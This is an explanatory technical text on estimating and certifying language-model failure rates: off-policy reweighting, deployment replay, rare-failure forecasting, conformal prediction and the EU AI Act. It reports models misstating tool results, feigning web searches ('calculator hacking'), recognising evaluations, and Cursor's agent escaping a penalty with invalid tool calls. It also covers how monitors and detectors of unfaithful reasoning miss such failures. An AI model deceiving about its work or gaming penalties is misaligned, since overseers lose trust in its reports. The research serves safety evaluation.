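The simplest estimate averages the scores of the old model's answers, each weighted by its importance ratio, as in the multiplication example. This estimate becomes unreliable for long answers because the variance of the ratio grows exponentially with length.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They estimated the quality of five policies and counted how often the estimates ranked a pair correctly. A standard version of reweighting ranked 38% of pairs correctly and a version with smoothed weights 47%, both worse than guessing. One policy was a clone of the model that had written the logs, so the ratios between the two models' probabilities should all have been 1. However, the effective sample size for the clone was only 26% of the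 full number, because the software returned unreliable probabilities for recorded text.

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% but did not rescue the estimates. Landesberg and Narayan blame coverage. Suppose that answers of some kind make up a share α of the new model's output but only a share β of the logs. They prove that the standard error is then at least

(α ÷ √β) × σ ÷ √n

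where σ is the smallest spread of scores among such answers. With α at 90% and β at 1%, the first factor is 9, so the logs must be 81 times as large to make up for it. Smoothing does not remove this minimum.

Reweighting is more practical when the model chooses from a small set of options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach's choice of tool and style at each turn. The weights were rarely extreme, and capping them at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. But the paper treats each turn separately and does not claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation.

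### Adding a judge's prediction

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a judge's scores for the new model's answers, then corrects them using the old answers that people have scored:

average of ĝ over new answers + average of r × (g − ĝ) over old answers

Here ĝ is the judge's score, g is the human score, and r is the importance ratio. The estimate is right on average if either the judge's scores or the ratios are right.

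Suppose a judge gives the new model's answers an average score of 80% but overrates long-winded answers by 10 points. The old model's answers were long-winded 10% of the time, and the new model's are long-winded 50% of the time. Without ratios, the correction is 10% of 10 points, or 1 point, which gives 79%. Weighting the long-winded answers by their ratio of 5 raises the correction to 5 points, which gives the correct score of 75%.

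The example works because it has only two kinds of answer. For real texts, the ratio applies to the exact sequence of tokens, and most old answers are much less likely under the new model. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that the correction then almost vanishes in a sample of ordinary size, leaving the judge's uncorrected assessment.

Their method replaces the ratios with similarity of meaning. A separate network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the method adds each new answer's weight to the nearest old answer that a person has scored. It needs no token probabilities, and it beat the other estimators in their tests. It may be less reliable for reasoning models, since a solution with one wrong digit can be very close in meaning to a correct one.

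### High-confidence lower bounds

An estimate that is right on average is not yet a promise. Thomas and colleagues (2015) developed lower bounds that the true performance exceeds with a chosen confidence. The version in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) relies on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which for weighted scores between 0 and b gives

lower bound = R̂ − √(2V × log(2 ÷ δ) ÷ n) − 7b × log(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (3(n − 1))

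where R̂ is the reweighted average, V the variance of the weighted scores and δ the accepted chance of error.

At 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.6 × b ÷ n. For fresh answers scored from 0 to 1, b is 1, so 1,000 answers reduce the term to 0.009. In the earlier example with token ratios of 1.1, a rollout's ratio reached 13,780 after 100 tokens. With b that large, reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 12 million answers.

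Capping the weights keeps the lower bound valid, because it can only reduce an average of positive scores, but it may remove most of the evidence of success. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports a comparison in which the bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed near zero at every sample size. The paper notes that a tight bound can require 10 million recorded trajectories. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) offers methods that need far less data, but their confidence levels are only approximate.

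### Replaying recorded requests

Classical off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can run the new policy yet. Landesberg and Narayan observe that with language models, generating text is cheap but reliable scores are expensive. In their benchmark, scoring fresh answers with a calibrated judge ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for a doubly robust estimate. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people. The calibration still has to hold for each new policy, and a small set of reference scores for a deliberately unhelpful policy showed that it failed there.

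A developer can therefore give recorded requests to the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, do this as follows:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to and including each message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader counts the known kinds.
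4. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations.

If the message opens the conversation, the new model's reply is a fresh sample from the policy that people will use. The only assumption about the data is that users will keep sending similar requests. From the second turn on, the user's messages also depend on the old model's replies. Suppose a user asks for trains to York, the old model asks for a date, and the user writes "Friday". A new model that would have listed today's trains without asking might never receive that message. The replay therefore tests the new model on an off-policy prefix, which the old model helped to create.

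To measure how much the source of the prefixes affects the estimate, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and from its own later use. Differences between the two sets of prefixes would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the production system. However, the two models were closely related and the conversations were ordinary chat. The effect could be larger for an agent whose early choices determine what follows.

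### What OpenAI's forecasts got right

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12, and OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts predicted it in seven. In three of the other six, the difficult prompts had produced no failures from either model, so they gave no direction.

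The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production data. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
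| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. A preregistered test also failed to show that replay was better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Replay did better on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was most useful where behaviour changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning. But with errors as large as the one for calculator hacking, a replayed rate can't serve as an upper limit without a large margin.

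Replay has another advantage over written tests: models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of runs on traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A replay is therefore less likely to make a model behave better than it would in real use.

Agents are harder to replay because the recorded tool results are responses to the old model's calls. If the new model runs a different command, the developer needs a new output, and running the command on a live system could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the codebase as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. When a judge was shown a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the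 real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation is therefore convincing, but the judge could miss a rare tool error that matters for safety.

Outside researchers can rarely access private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates were informative for ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agentic work, which is rare in those older conversations. According to *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI now replays its own conversations as part of its safety review before release.

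### How many clean runs a promise takes

Suppose that the new model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then below 3 ÷ n. A promise of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and less than 1 in a million takes 3 million. At four GPU-minutes per run, these would use 2,000 and 200,000 GPU-hours. Even the first promise would allow up to 100 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests.

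A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer would need about 47,000 runs to keep it at 1 in 10,000. The bound also rises if the grader misses failures. With a grader that catches only 80% of them, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 1 in 8,000.

Looking for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.9 in 100,000. For one known behaviour and a perfect grader, the 3 ÷ n rule would have given 0.4 in 100,000.

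Repeated prompts weaken the bound because the runs are no longer independent. Suppose that the 30,000 runs consist of 3,000 prompts with ten attempts each. Some prompts may be bad, meaning that the model can fail on them, while it never fails on the others. What the clean runs establish depends on how consistently it fails on the bad ones:

| Chance of failure per attempt at a bad prompt | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
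|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Close to 0% | 1 in 10,000 |

If the model always fails on a bad prompt, the nine extra attempts add no information, so the sample is effectively just the 3,000 different prompts. GPT-6 Astra came close to this on Microsoft's office tasks, most of which it either always passed or always failed.

Related prompts cause the same problem. If a program generates all 30,000 prompts from 300 templates, and failure depends only on the template, the bound is 1 in 100. But rewording a request can change the risk enormously. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a harmful request that the model Phi-4 answered about once in a million attempts. One ordinary rewording raised the estimated rate to 19%. Testing the original wording a million times without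 a failure would have given almost no information about the risk of the reworded request.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling fails on old logs partly because nobody chose the logs for that purpose. Angell and colleagues instead build their own behaviour policy by shifting the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its importance ratio.

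Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in ten. If every harmful answer's probability differs by this same factor of 1,000, each gets a weight of 0.001. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If 500 runs of the real model produced no harmful answers, they would only show that the rate is below 1 in 170.

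Long answers would normally make the ratios unmanageable. The method limits this by having the altered model write only the first part of an answer and the real model write the rest, so every later token has a ratio of 1. It matched estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tests covered single replies from small models without separate reasoning. Extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users respond, which would bring back the problem of later turns.

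Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's logits with those of a version that has had less safety training. They measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests, using blends in which compliance is common, and extrapolate the trend to estimate the rate for the safer model.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

A developer who has tested only a thousand requests may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. If the points lie roughly on a line, extending it gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

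Suppose that one prompt in 10 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. This gives failure probabilities of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 1,000, 1.7% for the worst in 10,000 and 6.5% for the worst in 100,000.

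Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these tests, they saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

A small test set may miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) splits the forecast error into random noise, the error from assuming a straight line where the relationship is curved, and the effect of a missing kind of prompt. For all eleven models tested on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecast underestimated how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word.

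To fix this, they train the model until the line fits. At each step, they randomly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the simulated deployment, and take the squared error of the forecast as the loss. A model could reduce this loss by becoming riskier, so they apply a gradient only if it would lower the corresponding risk score.

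In the main language-model experiment, a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training only to reduce leaks lowered the worst leak probability about as much but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 6, so lower risk alone does not explain the gain. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, no more than with ordinary reward training.

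When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the untrained model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7. But that training required examples from the deployment families, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

Training against a risk score could also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer continuations from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. On the toxic prompts, their first training runs ruined the model's replies. Gentler training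 avoided this and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

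## What a guarantee under changed conditions must assume

A failure rate measured before release applies to the conditions of the test. To turn it into a guarantee about later use, a developer has to state what counts as a failure, which uses the guarantee covers, how long it lasts, the highest failure rate allowed and the level of confidence.

A complete promise about an agent that changes hotel bookings might be that, over the next three months, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests from this hotel's customers will leave a booking that breaks company policy, with 95% confidence. The rate means little unless the promise says whose requests it covers, because a model can do well on one kind of task and badly on another, as in Microsoft's benchmark. The period matters because customers, company policy and the agent's software all change. The confidence level describes the test procedure, so a developer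 who makes many promises at 95% confidence should expect up to 1 in 20 of them to be false even if nothing changes.

### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee without assuming that the model is any good. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the method chooses how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. In the common "split" version:

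1. The developer collects m questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Each question gets a score for how badly the model rated the right answer, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new question, the model returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

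With 999 questions and α at 10%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the model returns every answer to which it assigns a probability of at least 15%.

The proof assumes only that the new question is *exchangeable* with the 999 held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 questions is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. A poor model satisfies the guarantee by returning large sets, which Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, calls uninformative.

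The 90% is an average over all questions. The sets could contain the right answer for 95% of 900 ordinary questions and only 45% of 100 unusual ones. According to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a 2021 proof rules out exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution.

The guarantee also does not apply to the answers a user is most likely to trust. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions produce a set with a single answer, and 80 of those answers are wrong, while only 20 of the other 600 sets miss the right answer. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but a system that acts only on the single answers is wrong 20% of the time.

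*Risk control* can limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. One method, Learn-then-Test, can set the confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. The developer lists possible thresholds from strict to permissive and tests them in that order on fresh labelled cases. A threshold passes if an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered cases is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. The system can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes by mistake, so the chance of this stays within the chosen level however long the list is.

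Such a test needs enough data to give a threshold a fair chance of passing. With a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, a threshold at which the system answers only 29 test cases passes only if all 29 answers are right. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered cases to pass 80% of the time. If the developer wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 tools, each tool needs 450 answered cases. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, that rises to 13,407 per tool.

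Some risk-control methods guarantee only that the error rate meets its target on average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. In Huang's experiments on medical images, one such method missed its target more than the allowed 20% of the time, while a version with a stated confidence level stayed within that limit.

### What exchangeability excludes

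Exchangeability fails if new users arrive, the right answers change or the developer updates the model. It can also fail when the questions, right answers and model weights all stay the same.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) set conformal thresholds for eight small language models under twelve combinations of sampling temperature and number format. They then ran the models with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the target was for the prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They contained it 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same settings, but only 63.9% on average when it came from the other eleven combinations, and 50.8% with the worst of these.

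Changing a model's temperature can change which answers a threshold keeps, because it changes the probabilities on which the scores depend. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model assigns a probability of 25% to the right answer and 75% to a wrong one, odds of 1 to 3. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 1 to 9, so the right answer's probability falls to 10%. A threshold that keeps every answer above 20% therefore keeps the right answer at a temperature of 1 but drops it at 0.5.

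The damage varied with the task. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on a set of phone commands it stayed within a few points of the target. The averages also mix changes of temperature with changes of number format, so they do not isolate the harm from compression. Doula and Mühlhäuser then computed a threshold for every combination of settings and used the most permissive one. This restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases, but it made the sets larger and protects only against settings that the developer thought to test.

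A developer can also invalidate a guarantee by looking at the data too early. Priye and colleagues list four things that must be fixed before anyone draws the certification sample: the confidence score, the groups that receive separate guarantees, the order of the thresholds and the distribution. If a developer tries ten scoring rules on the sample and certifies the one that looks best, the guarantee no longer holds with the stated confidence.

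### Weaker premises

Some guarantees still hold when conditions change by a limited amount. The simplest uses total variation, the share of probability that differs between testing and use. No event's probability can rise by more than this amount. If 5% of the probability has moved, a 10% limit on the failure rate becomes 15%. This bound is almost useless for rare failures, since a 1% shift raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

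A bound on ratios is better suited to rare failures. Suppose that no type of case is more than B times as common in use as in testing, and write f(x) for the chance that the model fails on a case of type x. Then

failure rate in use = Σ use(x) × f(x) ≤ Σ B × test(x) × f(x) = B × failure rate in testing

With B = 5, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in testing becomes a bound of 1 in 2,000 in use. To guarantee 1 in 10,000 in use, the developer would have to show 1 in 50,000 in testing, which takes about 150,000 runs without a failure by the 3 ÷ n rule. B plays the same role here as the coverage constant C in offline training.

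Types of case that never appeared in testing have no finite B, so the developer has to count them separately. If they make up a share s of real use, the bound on the failure rate becomes B × (tested rate) + s, because the model might fail on all of them. If B is 5, the tested rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and new types make up 0.1% of use, the bound rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 670.

B is hard to know. A developer can count how often each topic occurs, but the inequality has to hold for every type that affects the failure rate, including types that nobody has named. Suppose insurance requests rise from 10% to 20% of the total, a ratio of 2. If a storm also raises flood claims from 1 in 50 insurance requests to 1 in 2, flood claims go from 0.2% of all requests to 10%, a ratio of 50. People who look for failures on purpose can raise the ratio further, since anyone who finds a wording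 that causes a failure can send it as often as they like.

When the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, reweighting the tested failure rates gives a more precise estimate than the worst-case bound. Suppose that half the test cases are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. The overall tested rate is 0.55%. If hard cases make up 80% of real use, the new rate is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.82%. The largest ratio of a case type's share in use to its share in testing is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the ratio bound would give 1.6 × 0.55% = 0.88%. The reweighting calculation assumes that easy and hard cases each fail as often in use as they did in testing.

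### Certified abstention under two kinds of shift

Priye and colleagues tested cases where that assumption holds and cases where it does not. They used small classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by intent. The statistical problem is the same for reasoning models, but the figures are not estimates for them. The system answered only when its confidence passed a certified threshold, and the target was for 90% of its answers to be right. *Precision* is the share of its answers that were right, and *coverage* is the share of requests that it answered.

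The researchers' simplest change was to raise the share of requests that fell outside everything the assistant could do from about 6% to 30%. In the other experiments, the requests stayed the same, but some answers that had been confident and right now counted as wrong. A company does this to its own assistant when it shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
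|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight by the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight by estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident right answers become wrong | Recertify on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident right answers become wrong | Recertify on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

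Reweighting corrected for the change in mix only when it used the true ratios, which a developer would seldom know. With estimated ratios, the system answered more requests and missed its target.

Reweighting cannot help in the last two rows. The requests are as common as before, so every ratio is 1 and the weights change nothing. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* makes the same point about models that give way to social pressure, where the model's answer changes even though the question does not. Only new labels reveal such a change. Even with new labels, the 5% shift roughly halved the number of requests that the system could answer. At 10% it answered none, probably because its most confident answers were wrong about as often as the target allowed.

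### Why the alarm comes late

New labels arrive slowly, and in the meantime the system keeps answering under the old certificate. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals for change. When 2.5% of confident, correct answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

A rise in the error rate is hard to detect when few requests are labelled. Labelling one request in 20 yields 100 labels from 2,000 requests. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, those labels should contain seven or eight errors instead of five, but chance alone often produces a difference that large. A monitor that flagged it would also raise many false alarms.

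Monitors that need no labels react faster, but they detect changes in the data, harmful or not. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options. A test on the frequencies of the predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of changes in how common each right answer was. These changes, which other detectors missed, did not reduce accuracy. The distance between a new input and the familiar data was almost useless for predicting mistakes. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking knowledge questions.

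Developers may also use a trained detector to flag bad outputs, and that detector can fail when the model it watches changes. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful example above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

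| Detector applied to | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another model from the same family | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| An open model from a different family | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| A commercial model, after training on open ones | 0.52 to 0.60 |

Training the detector on three or four models raised the figure to 0.65, which is still poor. An ordinary weight update changes a model much less than replacing it does, so the detector's performance should drop less after one update. Given these results, though, developers have good reason to measure the drop.

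Over 80% of the disagreement between a detector's verdicts came from random variation between runs, and the rest came from the shift. Combining four runs of a detector worked nearly as well as the more elaborate method that Mohammad and colleagues designed to resist shifts. That method also had to abstain on 51% of cases to keep its certificate.

### Checking each output

A developer can avoid many of these assumptions by checking every answer before anyone uses it. Suppose that a model is wrong on a share e of requests, and that a checker passes every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the share of wrong ones is

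e × m ÷ (1 − e + e × m)

With e at 20% and m at 1%, this is 0.25%. If harder requests raise e to 60%, it becomes 1.5%. So an imperfect checker reduces the effect of a shift without removing it. If m is zero, no wrong answer gets through, however much the requests change. But most users may then get no answer.

Formal proofs come closest to this ideal. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how unusual the problem was. The remaining risk is mostly that the statement being proved doesn't capture what the user wanted. For example, if the statement requires only that a program return a list in sorted order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Most requests, such as advice on a contract or a summary of a meeting, have no formal statement to prove.

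Software tests are easier to write but much weaker, because they cover only the inputs that someone chose. A date function that fails in leap years passes any test that uses only dates from 2025 and 2026. The miss rate m can also change with the requests, or rise when a model trains against the checker. Cursor's agent, for example, learned to make invalid tool calls to escape a penalty. In either case, the developer needs a guarantee for the checker too.

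### Abstaining and limiting scope

Abstaining requires no checker, but it does require a confidence score that still ranks right answers above wrong ones after the shift. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds with Learn-then-Test and then tried them under nine kinds of shift, with three training runs each. They state plainly that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the certification data did not include, so they counted how often the error rate exceeded the 10% target:

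| Model and rule | Tests over target, of 27 | Average error among answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned risk score | 5 | 6.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest option probability | 15 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, conformal sets with one answer | 14 | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, learned risk score | 3 | 4.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, highest option probability | 5 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
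| Qwen3-4B, conformal sets with one answer | 9 | 12.1% | 73.8% |

The learned score and the highest probability used the same certification procedure, so the choice of score explains much of the difference in their results. The learned score combined several signs of uncertainty, including the gap between the two best options and the number of options. Conformal sets did worst on average, as expected, because they don't guarantee a low error rate among single answers.

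Abstention helps little when a model is confidently wrong. On two of the shifted tasks, Qwen3-0.6B got 30% to 60% of answers wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident.

A guarantee also covers fewer requests as the target gets stricter. Priye and colleagues certified a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that made single tool calls and got 83% of them right. The model could act on every request when the target was 70% right, but on 79% of requests when the target was 80%, and on only 17% when it was 90%. A target of 1 failure in 10,000 is far stricter than any in these experiments. The experiments also tested each call separately, whereas an agent may make hundreds in a row.

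Limiting a system's scope means refusing whole kinds of request in advance. This lowers B by removing the types of case that testing hardly covered. But some part of the system has to recognise what is out of scope, and models are often bad at this. When Saeed and colleagues deleted the right option from each list, so that every possible answer was wrong, Qwen3-4B with the learned score abstained on only 17.2% of the questions.

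Limits on what a system can do are more dependable than limits on what it should attempt. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever the user asks and however much its weights change. This guarantee holds only if the permission system works and no other tool can delete files. Such limits also rule out only the failures that the developer thought of, and they block every legitimate use of the prohibited action.

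### Staged release and renewed certification

A staged release tests a new model on a sample of real users instead of relying on an assumption about future ones. If a service receives a million requests a day, giving the new model 1% of them yields 30,000 requests in three days. That would be enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate if none of the answers failed and someone could verify that. But checking 30,000 answers takes a lot of work, and some failures come to light only months later. The test also exposes real people to the model's failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be about 30 failures during the trial.

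The sample can also be misleading. The requests are representative only if the service picks them at random, and volunteers for an early version may be more skilled than later users. Three days of requests in July are weak evidence of how a tax assistant will perform in April. Widening the release in steps helps, provided the developer keeps labelling answers at each step.

Every change to the weights or the serving software ends the guarantee, at least until new tests show that it still holds. Doula and Mühlhäuser's results suggest that this should include even a new default temperature. Each new round of tests is also another chance to issue a false certificate. If each certificate has a 5% chance of being false, and every release sits at its limit, the chance that at least one of 20 certificates is false is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the total at 5%, each certificate needs 99.75% confidence.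 For a bound of 1 in 10,000, this doubles the clean runs needed per release, from about 30,000 to 60,000.

At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, a developer would have to label 100 runs a minute to collect even 30,000 per version. A developer who updates that quickly can probably certify only much higher failure rates, or has to rely on checking individual outputs.

One way to reduce the burden is to release fewer versions. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it gives a statistically significant improvement on held-out cases and lowers accuracy on earlier tasks by at most five points. They then certify a new threshold for each known kind of data. After a series of such updates, Qwen3-4B answered 85.7% of its original kind of question with 4.7% errors, well below the 10% target. Qwen3-0.6B answered 64.5% with 11.6% errors, slightly above the target. In a sample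 of a few hundred answers, an excess of this size could be due to chance, and the certificate allowed a 10% risk of missing the target. Under the strict update rule, Qwen3-4B ended 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than with methods that accepted every update.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness only of systems that it classes as high-risk. The requirement applies to a general reasoning model when someone builds it into such a system, for example one that screens job applicants.

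Article 15, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interactions with people or other systems, and backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later training. The article also calls for measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, for which no bound on B is likely to hold.

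Of the five parts of a guarantee, the article specifies the period, which is the whole lifecycle. The European Commission's text of Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the provider's description of that purpose partly defines a population. The article sets no maximum failure rate or confidence level. The appliedAI Institute notes in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define these terms either. A provider could therefore declare an accuracy of 95% without stating how many cases it tested or how far real use may differ from them.

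Technical standards could fill in these details, and a system that meets an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Most of the standards do not exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by the laws in Annex I.
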